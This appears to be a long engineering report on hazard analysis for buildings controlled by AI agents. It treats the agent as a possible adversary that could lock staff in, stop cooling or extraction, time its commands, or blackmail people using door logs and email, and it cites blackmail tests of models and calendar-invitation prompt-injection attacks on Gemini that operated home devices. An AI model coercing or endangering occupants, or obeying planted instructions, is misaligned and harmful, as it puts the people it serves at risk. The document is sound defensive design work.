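In an STPA diagram, commands point down and feedback points up, so an analyst would normally draw the agent's messages to the operator as feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that mistaking a command for feedback usually matters little, because a later step looks for missing or late feedback. But that step might not catch a threat to leave the heating off until the operator approves an account, because the threat arrives on time and may be true. The handbook describes control as purposeful decisions made to achieve a goal, which includes such a threat. The team should therefore add a command arrow down from the agent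 to the operator and examine the messages it carries.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, prefer STPA for AI because older methods work best where accidents come from broken parts and the rest of the system behaves predictably. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside an AI company and set HAZOP aside because it assumes a clear design intent and no adversary. That reasoning suits a software company, but building equipment such as a ventilation duct does have a clear design intent. For a building, it makes sense to use HAZOP on the equipment and STPA on the commands, provided the team adds the adversary to both.

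### What could be chosen, timed and combined

According to *Integrate Cybersecurity into Process Hazard Analyses*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a traditional hazard analysis generally considers unintentional causes such as human error and faulty equipment. Independent faults seldom coincide and are not deliberately timed, whereas an agent can issue several harmful commands at once and choose a moment when they would do more damage.

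Review teams rely on the rarity of coincidences so often that they have a name for it. They dismiss a scenario as "double jeopardy" if it needs two independent causes at the same time. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute puts the chance of truly simultaneous causes at around one in 10,000 per year. Suppose the server-room lock jams shut for an hour once in ten years, and the cooling fails for an hour once a year. The two faults overlap if one starts within an hour before or after the other, a window of 2 hours out of the year's 8,760. The expected number of overlaps per year is

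0.1 × 1 × 2/8,760 ≈ 0.000023,

or one in about 44,000 years. An agent with access to both can produce the same overlap on any evening with two commands. Miller and Lakhani object to the double-jeopardy argument even in ordinary plants, because past catastrophes rarely had a single cause.

An agent can also choose when to act. STPA assumes a worst-case environment, which is cautious for a broken fan because most fans break under ordinary conditions. But an agent that reads the door log can tell when one technician is in the server room and everyone else has gone home, and it can delay a command until then.

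The nearest existing practice comes from industrial cybersecurity. Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a review of a finished HAZOP. For each scenario, the team asks whether an intruder in the control system could cause it and also defeat every safeguard. If there is even one safeguard the intruder could not defeat, such as a mechanical relief valve, the team moves on to the next scenario. In Marszal's example, a chemical reactor overheats when a flow of cool hydrogen stops. The HAZOP had credited two alarms that required operators to act and one automatic shutdown, all of which depended on computers. An intruder could close the hydrogen valve, freeze the operators' screens at the last good reading and block the automatic shutdown.

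A team can ask the same questions about the agent as about an intruder, but it must judge the answers more strictly. Marszal treats a hand valve with no computer attached as unhackable, but an agent that writes work orders can ask a caretaker to close it. Marszal also considers a relief valve enough because it prevents the explosion, but where the agent could withhold something, the team has to look for a substitute for it as well as a safeguard.

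Combinations soon become too many to check one by one. Eight kinds of command make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, which is manageable, but 200 separate actuators make 19,900 pairs. Starting from the injury is quicker. Miller and Lakhani advise teams to assume that the bad thing has happened and ask what could have detected it or limited the damage. Suppose a technician has died in the server room. The technician could not get out, the air was too hot or too low in oxygen, and nobody came. In the first draft of the design, the agent could cause all of this through the lock, the cooling or gas, and the alarms.

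### How fast the server room heats up

Nearly all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat. When the cooling stops, the laboratory's servers release 60 kW into 300 cubic metres of air. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and it takes about 1 kJ to warm a kilogram of air by 1 °C. The rate of warming is therefore

60 kJ/s ÷ (300 × 1.2 kg × 1 kJ/kg·°C) ≈ 0.17 °C per second,

or about 10 °C a minute. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the walls, floor and cabinets absorb nothing.

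Lin, Zhang and VanGilder say in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, that a room could easily warm by 5 °C a minute or more at first. The formula above gives about 7 °C a minute for their main example, a room of 2,880 cubic metres with 400 kW of servers. The warming then slows. In a simulated room of about 280 cubic metres, nearly the size of the laboratory's, the average air temperature rose by 4.1 °C in the first half-minute but by only 2.6 °C between the first minute and the fifth. (The paper also gives this room's load as 400 kW, which is probably a misprint, because that would heat the air by more than 70 °C a minute if nothing else absorbed the heat.) Erden (2013), in *Experimental and Analytical Investigation of the Transient Thermal Response*, found that a simulation predicted temperatures acceptably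 only when it included the heat capacity of the whole room as well as the servers.

Even so, people have very little time. Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* reports a study in which a typical data centre with 5 kW per cabinet, as in the laboratory, reached thermal shutdown within three minutes of a power outage. The shutdown would help a trapped technician, because servers that are off give off no heat. The room would be dangerously hot for a long stay but would not keep getting hotter. The team should check whether the agent can change the temperature at which the servers switch themselves off, because if it can, it could remove this limit.

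Whoever has to intervene also has only three minutes. One of the unsafe commands that Carlucci and colleagues identified is a stop order that arrives after the harm is done, because the approval procedure was slow or the warning sat in a queue. If the night guard has to phone a manager before stopping the agent, the team should record how long that call takes beside the time to harm.

### What the agent knows

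The models in Anthropic's blackmail tests got their leverage from email, and an agent that runs a building may have access to much more information. A door log can show which two people regularly stay late in the same room, or which chemist signed off a safety check without entering the laboratory, and cameras record visitors, illness and arguments.

An agent can cause harm by revealing information even if it has no intention to blackmail. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool worked as intended, and the harm came from using them together. To find such cases in advance,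 Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly, write down what each of them values, and restate each value as a possible loss. In the laboratory, the list would include cleaners and visitors, whom an engineer might forget.

Secrets fit awkwardly into a list of equipment. An agent can wait months before threatening to reveal one, and cutting its power does not retrieve a copy it has already sent elsewhere. Someone whose private life is about to become public has no backup comparable to a spare heater, so the fifth question has almost no good answers once the agent has read the material. The team therefore has to reduce what the agent reads. An agent that runs the ventilation needs to know whether a room is occupied but not who is in it, and it doesn't need staff email.

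The person an agent can blackmail may also control access to a manual fallback. For example, an agent could threaten to expose a caretaker's secret unless the caretaker locks the boiler room and goes home, which would put a hand-operated valve out of reach. For each fallback, the team should therefore write down who can operate it and make sure that at least two people can do so independently.

### Ranking the entries

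Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method to help power companies and other infrastructure owners identify the sabotage they should worry about most. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes the first stage, which ranks events by their consequences and largely ignores likelihood. The analysis assumes that the adversary already has access, all the passwords and a good knowledge of the equipment. That is close to the truth for an agent, because the owner gives it much of that access and information.

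The method scores each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. In the worked example, a plant loses its control system in a power interruption, and a steam turbine runs without oil and is destroyed. The event scores 38 out of 70, or 54%. But adding up the scores this way can give a fatal event a low total. Safety has a weight of 2 in the example, so an event that killed one technician and disturbed nothing else would score 10 out of 70, or 14%. Freeman and colleagues let users change the weights, but raising safety to the usual maximum of 3 would increase that event's score only to 15 out of 75, or 20%.

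For a building, it is better to score only the worst consequence, by the harm that would remain after people had done everything they could without the agent in the time available. In the table below, 5 means a likely death, 3 a serious injury, several days' closure or comparable harm to a person's private life, and 1 a nuisance or minor loss. The times are rough first estimates, except the server room's.

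| What the agent could do | Time to harm | Who is exposed | What people can do without the agent | Leverage | Is cutting the power harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the server room and release the gas | About 5 minutes | Technician inside | Nothing from inside; a colleague could force the door | 5 | Yes, the door stays locked |
| Stop fume extraction and silence the alarm | Minutes | Lone night worker | Nothing until someone notices the vapour | 5 | Yes, the fans stop |
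| Lock the server room and stop the cooling | Minutes for servers, longer for people | Technician inside | Wait for the servers to switch off; a colleague could force the door | 3 | Yes, the door stays locked |
| Stop fume extraction, with the alarm working | Minutes | People at the benches | Close the cupboards, leave and abandon experiments | 3 | Yes, the fans stop |
| Stop the server-room cooling, with the door open | About 3 minutes | Everyone who uses the servers | Switch the servers off and wait for repairs | 3 | Yes, unless the servers lose power too |
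| Disclose camera footage, door logs or email | Any time | Anyone on record | Almost nothing once a copy exists | 3 | No, but it doesn't help |
| Turn off the heating in January | Hours | Staff, water pipes | Go home, bring heaters, drain the pipes | 1 | Yes, the boiler stops |
| Lock the laboratory doors | At once | Up to 60 people | Use the inside handles or a key | 1 | No, the locks open |
| Release the gas, with the server-room door open | About 5 minutes | Technician inside | Walk out | 1 | No, but the room loses its fire protection |

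This ranking puts deaths nobody has seen above a cold office, which happens most winters, and a finance director might object to that. An ordinary HAZOP still has to cover the cold office, using estimates of how often things break, but no such estimates exist for an agent's choices. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards at all because they lacked data on both likelihood and severity and did not want to give a false impression of precision. A building's owner can at least estimate severity by measuring the rooms and counting the people in them.

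The scores are a matter of judgment, so two teams would not produce identical tables. The team should include people who operate the equipment, as Miller and Lakhani recommend, because a caretaker, for example, may know that the spare key is missing.

Heating ranks near the bottom because the laboratory's staff can go home, but the same boiler would rank near the top in the care home. The ranking also shows where a small change would reduce the agent's leverage most. A mechanical handle inside the server-room door would move the first row to the bottom and cut its leverage from 5 to 1. Other fallbacks are weaker than they seem. For example, a call-out engineer can help one building, but not hundreds that run the same agent and need help on the same night.

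In five of the top six rows, cutting the power either causes the harm or leaves someone trapped while it happens. An emergency switch that turned off everything the agent controls would free anyone locked in a laboratory, but it would also stop the fume extraction fans and leave the server-room door locked. Anyone installing such a switch first needs another way to keep the fans running and open the door.

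## What smart-home and building failures show

People in private homes, a hotel and an office building have already lost control of the heat, locks and lights around them. Former husbands caused some of these cases, criminals caused others, and a computer fault caused one. None involved an AI agent pursuing its own goal, but they are still the best evidence of what occupants lose when someone else controls their equipment, and of how they regain control.

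### A partner with the password

A smart home has a thermostat, locks, lights or cameras that people can operate over the internet, usually from a phone. In June 2018, Bowles reported in the New York Times article *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* that abusers were using these devices against their partners. One woman told a helpline that her air conditioner had switched off without her touching it. Another said the code for her front door changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when no one was there.

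For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed three victims of partner abuse and 17 people who support victims, who described 39 cases involving connected devices. Hidden cameras and trackers came up most often. About a third of the participants described partners who changed the temperature, flickered the lights or made noise through speakers and televisions. Two participants described partners who cut off access to something. One abuser locked the victim out of the house by changing the code on a shared lock. In another case, flickering lights kept the victim awake and temperature swings raised the energy bill.

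Nobody has a good estimate of how common this is. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that about half of the women they had seen in the previous four weeks had experienced abuse involving technology. Usually the abuser had signed in to the woman's accounts or used her phone, and trackers and spyware were much rarer. In Britain, referrals to the charity Refuge's team for technology and economic abuse rose from 542 to 967 in the year to March 2026. Many of those cases have nothing to do with smart homes. Of the 967 people, 414 reported economic abuse, and The Independent says most reports concern wearables such as smartwatches, though abusers also use locks and heating.

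These abusers are the closest human parallel to a hostile agent because they often don't need to break in. In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) reviewed 320 web pages, found 32 types of device used for abuse, and sorted the methods into four patterns. They consider "Intended Use" the hardest to stop. In this pattern, the abuser owns or shares a device the victim knows about, and abuses the victim by using the device for its main purpose, such as turning a thermostat down until the house is too cold. A stronger password doesn't help, because the abuser is the account holder and the thermostat is working correctly. An agent with its own account on a building management system would be in the same position.

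Many smart devices require a single administrator account, which lets whoever installed them lock everyone else out of the settings. Sometimes a partner moves out and still has a working account, which Stephenson and colleagues call "Unauthorized Access". A building would have the same problem if its owner replaced the agent but left the old agent's account active.

Designers tend to overlook attackers like these. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, argue that the usual methods for finding threats focus on technical systems and handle threats between people poorly. Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, review earlier findings and conclude that smart homes make abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser.

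Poor records are probably part of the reason for the low risk. One adviser told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman whose partner was harassing her with a thermostat. She couldn't prove it was him, although nobody else could control it. Another participant's doorbell kept a log of who had watched the video, but the partner could delete entries. Courts can act when evidence exists. In November 2026 an appeals court in Washington state upheld a five-year protection order against a man accused of monitoring his former wife through an Alexa speaker, her email and her finances, according to Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026).

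Getting control back often took someone with power over the abuser or the account. At one restraining-order hearing, the judge asked the abuser for the thermostat code, and the victim could then reset it. Another participant wanted a partner's account removed from the doorbell during their separation, but Amazon said it could not unlink the account without the partner's password. Removing the devices caused other problems. One woman who wanted to get rid of her smart lights first had to work out how to keep enough light to feel comfortable and sleep.

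Victims also risked retaliation. An abuser whose camera stops working knows that the victim has found it, and Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new vector for domestic abuse* warns that removing devices can lead to violence. Many victims therefore change nothing. Most of the harassment in these cases is not coercion by Nozick's definition, because the abuser demands nothing, but the risk of retaliation works like Schelling's deterrence even if nobody states a threat. An operator could end up in the same position with an agent, because a manual fallback for one service, such as the boiler, helps much less while the agent can retaliate through another, such as the doors.

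Under the California Legislature's *SB 50* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a victim can ask the company that manages the accounts to end an abuser's access. The company has two business days to comply and must not notify the abuser, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. That would have helped with the doorbell, but it would not guarantee heating over a January weekend, because the deadline for a request sent on Friday evening might not fall until Tuesday. The house also needs a heating control on the wall that the account holder cannot override.

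### More authority than the task needs

An app can also receive powers that nobody meant to give it. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings, which then had more apps than any other smart-home platform. It found that 55% of the apps did not use all the rights over devices that came with their permissions, and 42% had received permissions they had neither requested nor used. SmartThings granted rights in bundles, so an app that only needed to lock the front door at night could also unlock it. Developers often could not have avoided this, according to a passage of the study quoted by Pindrop.

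The researchers then used the surplus access to plant new codes in a door lock, steal existing codes, disable the vacation mode that protects an empty house, and set off a false fire alarm. No household lost anything in these demonstrations. The researchers told SmartThings about the flaws in December 2015, but they could still read and change lock codes when they checked again the following spring, according to *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016).

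A building's owner should check which permissions the platform has granted the agent, because they may go beyond what the installer requested. If the building management system has only one permission for all doors, an agent that needs to open the lobby each morning can also lock the server room.

A related fault let a software engineer see inside thousands of homes in February 2026. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI vacuum with a game controller, using an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries then responded to him as their operator and gave him live video, sound and floor plans, according to DroneXL (2026). He had used only his own vacuum's credential, but the server checked only that he was a customer, not which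 vacuum was his.

The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) records that DJI fixed the flaw. A robot vacuum gives an intruder little physical leverage, since anyone can pick it up and switch it off. But the owners had no reason to do so, because they did not know that a stranger could see their living rooms. Those images would have been far more useful to a blackmailer than control of the vacuum's movements.

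An AI assistant's surplus authority can come from combining tools. People use Google's Gemini to read their email and calendars and also to operate devices at home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants in which an outsider planted instructions in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The assistant followed them and operated connected windows, lights and a boiler, and in another attack it streamed video of the user. Reading an invitation and switching on a boiler are both ordinary tasks for such an assistant, but nothing separated the two, so anyone who could send the user an invitation could use it to control the boiler.

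The researchers rated 73% of the risks to users as high or critical. They reported the attacks to Google, which introduced protections. The researchers judged that such measures could lower the risks to between very low and medium. Home users are safer as a result, but the assessment covers the attacks Google knew about, and Habdank's lunar habitat tests a year later suggest that a filter could easily miss the next version of an attack.

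### Locked out

In 2021 a technician told the security company Limes Security that he could no longer control his building's lights, heating and ventilation, as the investigators recall in *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating*. The building, a German office, used KNX, a standard that links the small controllers for such equipment. KNX controllers can be locked with a digital key, which is then needed to change their programs. The attackers had erased the programs and taken control of the key, so the owners could not load new programs. The attack disabled three-quarters of the building's automation devices, according to SoS-VO's *Lights Out*.

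Staff ran the lights by hand at the central circuit breakers. This was a real but crude fallback, since a breaker can light a floor but cannot hold a room at 20 °C. Dark Reading reports that Limes Security eventually recovered the key from the memory of a disabled device, which let the engineers reprogram the rest. Eberstaller adds in *House of Br1cks*, his slides on the investigation, that the key was unencrypted and worked on every device, so the attackers' carelessness let the owners back in. Another European engineering firm soon contacted Limes Security about a very similar attack.

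Much of the advice that followed assumes an outside attacker. *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022), a bulletin from the manufacturer, ABB, says owners can easily avoid these attacks by never making the installation directly accessible from the internet. That doesn't protect against an agent the owner has connected on purpose. The US agency CISA passes on a more useful recommendation from the KNX Association that installers always set the key themselves and give it to the building's owner with the project documents. This also helps against an agent, provided the agent cannot read those documents.

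In January 2017, a ransomware attack stopped the Romantik Seehotel Jägerwirt in Austria from making new key cards and disabled its reservation and cash systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Many reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Hotel ransomware attack leaves guests locked out of rooms* (2017), wrongly said that hackers had locked guests out, and some outlets suggested that guests were trapped inside. Infopackets' *Hotel Ditches Key Cards After Ransomware Attack* traces the mistake to the rewriting and translation of the hotel's own press release. One of the first outlets to run the story retracted it, according to SecureHotel's *hotel hacked, guests NOT trapped in their rooms, but security upgraded, nonetheless* (2017). The manager, Christoph Brandstätter, told reporters that nobody could have been locked in, because fire codes require hotel doors to open from the inside even when the system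 fails (Morris, 2017).

The attackers still got €1,500, or about €8 for each of the 180 guests. The hotel was full, and Brandstätter said he had no choice but to pay. The door handles protected the guests, but nothing similar protected the manager, who depended on the attackers for key cards, bookings and payments. An agent that ran the front desk but controlled no locks would have had the same leverage over him.

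The Cellmate, a chastity device from the Chinese company Qiui, locks around the wearer's penis and is opened with a phone app. It had no manual release. In October 2020 the British security firm Pen Test Partners disclosed flaws that would let anyone lock the device and trap the wearer, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use ransomware to lock up internet-enabled chastity belts*. Bitdefender reports that someone then locked wearers in and demanded ransoms. In one message quoted by Star Observer, the attacker asked for 0.02 bitcoin and threatened to leave the wearer locked in forever.

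Qiui's founder, Jake Guo, denied that users could get stuck. In an AFP report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2020), he said they could contact customer support or break the cap open with a screwdriver. He added that a traditional steel cage was much riskier, because a wearer who lost the key would need a grinder or a bolt cutter. He may be right about steel, but no stranger can take the keys to thousands of padlocks at once. The screwdriver weakens the threat only if the wearer knows about it when the ransom message arrives. A wearer who has never seen the company's video will compare the ransom with being stuck for good, and so greatly overestimate L, the loss from refusing.

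### A failure without an attacker

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to many other companies, cut off Eight Sleep's beds from the software that controlled their heating, cooling and tilt. Some beds stayed at full heat and others stuck in a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, and one woman had to unplug hers. The chief executive apologised and promised to "outage-proof" the beds, and the company soon began to distribute a fix.

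*Incident 1243* in the AI Incident Database records that the beds reportedly stayed at their previous settings. Keeping the last setting is reasonable for a lamp but not for a heater, which may have been running hard only to warm a cold bed. In a post the database reproduces, one owner complained of lying there sweating, unable to turn the heat down or off. A building run by an agent on a remote server would depend on that server in the same way, and a single outage could affect every building that used the agent.

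The dependence is avoidable. Most smart-home devices need a Wi-Fi connection, but some receive their commands through a hub in the house and keep working when the internet is down (Fingas, 2026, *How to keep your smart home running*). A buyer can check whether a thermostat does by disconnecting the house from the internet and trying to turn up the heat.

### Where the parallel stops

Most of the people behind these cases were remote, slow or unskilled. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) notes that the tools abusive partners use mostly require very little technical skill. A former husband who wants to turn down the heat at 3 a.m. usually has to be awake to do it, and he is targeting only one house. Nothing in the reports suggests that the attackers in Germany or Austria knew who was in the building or timed their attacks accordingly. A capable agent could learn who was inside,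 choose its timing to suit, and send commands to hundreds of devices within seconds.

An agent's speed matters most during recovery. Limes Security had time to search a device's memory because nobody was undoing its work. An agent that was still connected could have locked each controller again as soon as the engineers repaired it. Gaining access to these systems is also becoming possible with less skill. Azdoufal reached thousands of homes by accident, with an AI assistant doing much of the technical work.

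In other ways, an abusive partner is more dangerous than an agent. A partner can come to the house, assault someone who resists, and replace whatever the victim removes. One woman in the interviews had more than ten trackers put on her car over several months. An agent without a robot would need to persuade a person to do such things. Victims may also have to prove that the devices are theirs. One participant learned that a divorce court would have to decide who controlled the light bulbs. A company that owns its building has no such dispute with its agent and can order an installer to disconnect the agent from the network.

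These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because journalists and researchers were looking for failures, but they show the same weaknesses in very different equipment. Excess privilege exposed the SmartThings locks and the DJI vacuums. Abusers controlled a whole house through one account, and in another case a single key locked most of an office. The beds and the chastity device relied on a remote service for functions a button could have handled. They had no proper local override, so users had to pull a plug or use a screwdriver.

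| Case | Authority misused | What people lost | How they got it back | Missing separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive partners, since 2018 | Valid account, often the only administrator | Heat, light, sleep, entry to the house, privacy | Court order, new passwords, removing devices; some never did | Controls for occupants that the account holder cannot override |
| SmartThings, 2016 (demonstration) | App permissions wider than the task | Secrecy of door codes, a trustworthy fire alarm | Company worked on fixes; lock codes still exposed months later | Separate rights for each action, such as locking and unlocking |
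| Gemini, 2025 (demonstration) | The user's own authority over home devices | Control of windows, lights and boiler | Google added protections | A barrier between reading outsiders' text and operating devices |
| DJI vacuums, 2026 | One customer's credential | Privacy of about 7,000 homes | DJI fixed the flaw | A check of which customer owns which machine |
| German office, 2021 | Key meant to protect the controllers | Lights, heating, ventilation, shutters | Circuit breakers for the lights, then recovery of the key | Reprogramming rights out of reach of the everyday network |
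| Cellmate, 2020–21 | Remote command to lock | Release from the device | Screwdriver or customer support | A manual release independent of the app |
| Austrian hotel, 2017 | Control of the hotel's computers | New key cards, bookings, payments; no guest was trapped | Paid €1,500 | A second way to issue keys and run the front desk |
| Eight Sleep beds, 2025 | None; a remote service failed | Control of heat and position | Unplugged the bed or waited | Basic controls that work without the internet |

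## Building interlocks that do not depend on the agent

The owners of the Eight Sleep beds lacked a control that worked without the company's servers. Refineries and chemical plants have had a similar safeguard for decades, a second set of sensors and valves that shuts equipment down whatever the main control system is doing. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) explain how to design one. IEC 61508 covers safety systems with electrical or programmable parts in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same method to process plants. Both were written with broken parts and human error in mind, so a designer has to check which of their calculations still hold when an agent causes the trouble.

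### Separating control from protection

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, illustrate the separation of control and safety systems with a storage tank. A control system opens and closes a valve to fill the tank. If that system fails with the valve open, the tank can overflow. The safety system therefore has its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve, and it acts only if the liquid rises too high.

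The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) did not allow designers to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. Designers who want to claim a lower rate must build the control system to the safety standard too.

A control system can still serve as a protection layer, one of several separate barriers between a fault and an injury. On the Kenexis podcast, Ed Marszal, who sits on the American committee for the standard, gives the example of a gas heater for liquid flowing through tubes. If the pump fails and the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The safety system would put the flame out, but relighting it is slow because operators have to purge the firebox first. Many plants therefore delay the full shutdown and let the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first.

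Under the current edition, a designer can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for this layer. Marszal adds that the layer probably deserves no credit if a fault in the same control loop stopped the flow, because the failed part can't be expected to start working again in time to help. An agent that can write to the control system can create this situation deliberately by stopping the flow and cancelling the response. The control system should therefore get no credit in any scenario that the agent could start.

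Independent interlocks are harder to build for robots and other machines. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Chapter 7. Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that manufacturers build many of a machine's safety functions into its control system. An agent that could reprogram that controller might be able to change both the machine's movement and the protection against it.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

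Suppose the pump that circulates water through the laboratory's boiler fails once in ten years. The water stops moving and gets hotter. The building management system should then turn the burner down, but fails to do so one time in ten. An alarm should bring the caretaker to switch the burner off, and this also fails one time in ten. With no other protection, the boiler would overheat dangerously

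0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year,

or once in 1,000 years. Engineers call this multiplication a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Both layers rely on the building management system. Marszal explains that the committee considered a limit of one such item per scenario too restrictive and settled on two.

If the owner wants no more than one such accident in 100,000 years, the boiler's cut-out has to reduce the rate by another factor of 100. The cut-out consists of the temperature switch and the spring-closed fuel valve. On average, it may fail at most once in every 100 times it has to act. The average chance of such a failure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the IEC divides the required values into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

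| SIL | PFD, for functions that rarely have to act | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act often or constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The boiler's cut-out needs a probability of failure on demand below 0.01, so the owner should specify safety integrity level (SIL) 2. IEC 61508 sets the boundary between functions that act rarely and those that act often at one demand a year. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements* gives SIL 3 as the highest level in process plants for functions that rarely act. When an analysis calls for SIL 4, IEC advises designers to consider making the process itself safer or adding more layers of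 protection.

These numbers cover random hardware failures, but not a misplaced switch or a programming mistake. IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many such causes only by judgment, so a SIL also sets requirements for how people design, check and maintain the function. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508, whose final voting stage closed on 13 November 2026, distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and its "systematic capability", which concerns design errors.

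### Calculating the probability of failure

A fuel valve that has stuck open looks the same as a working one until someone tests it or the boiler overheats. Suppose the cut-out's sensor, logic and valve together develop such hidden faults at a constant rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 57 years. The owner tests the whole chain at intervals of length T and repairs any fault.

At time t after a successful test, the probability that the cut-out has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It grows from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average over the interval is

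PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088, just inside the range for SIL 2. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that at this failure rate, about 56 yearly tests will pass before one finds a fault. A maintenance manager might never see a test find a fault in their career, and could easily conclude that the tests are a waste of money.

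The owner could add a second complete channel, with its own switch and valve, so that the boiler overheats only if both channels fail. If the channels were fully independent, the chance that both had failed by time t would be (λt)². The average over the interval would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than with one channel.

Real channels share some weaknesses. The same dirt can block both valves, or one technician can set both switches too high. Such common-cause failures make up a share β of each channel's failure rate, and engineers treat them as one extra component whose failure disables everything:

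PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

For β = 5%, the first term is about 0.00009 and the second about 0.00044, for a total of 0.00053. Common causes account for 83% of this, and the second channel makes the cut-out only 17 times more reliable. A third identical channel would lower the PFD only to about 0.00044. A channel of a different kind would probably lower it more, because it would share fewer weaknesses with the first.

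*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), part of a research project on accident risks in the petroleum industry, bases its values of β on operating experience, none of which includes an AI agent. β is the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. If one password opens the settings of both channels, an agent that has the password can disable both, so β is effectively 100% and the second channel adds no protection against that agent.

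Two other assumptions make the result look better than it may be. One is that each test finds every fault, which the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) addresses in a worked example for the process industry. Suppose the caretaker tests the single-channel cut-out by pressing the temperature switch by hand. This checks the valve, but not whether the switch still responds to heat. If the test misses 10% of possible faults, and those remain hidden for the boiler's 20-year life, the PFD becomes

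0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 0.025,

where 0.175 is λT/2 with T set to 20 years. The cut-out then meets only SIL 1.

The other assumption is that repairs take no time. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, technicians take both channels out of service for a month whenever either needs repair, while the plant keeps running. The repairs then contribute 57 times as much to the PFD as hidden faults do. Keeping the boiler off during a repair avoids this, if the building can do without heat.

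### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the older Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and that its hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of those circuits and interlocks. It installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died.

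The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the effects and nobody was injured. The machine in Tyler lacked these interlocks, so the two cases offer an unusually close comparison of the same fault with and without them.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. After the second accident, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. The calculation still omitted the software. An owner makes the same mistake by calculating a PFD of 0.00053 for two channels and forgetting that the agent can change the settings of both.

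In November 1985 a Canadian regulator asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed before February 1987, when AECL announced a circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high. The American regulator, the FDA, also insisted on an interlock for the turntable that moved parts of the machine into the beam, because it had concluded that it could not find every way the software might fail.

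Leveson and Turner object to blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a software error alone. The machine's radiation sensors also became saturated in the intense beam and indicated a low dose, so operators had no sign of an overdose except the patients' reactions. An interlock's sensors therefore have to work under accident conditions as well as normal ones. Leveson and Turner recommend that engineers keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and never make software solely responsible for safety. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

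### Testing for independence

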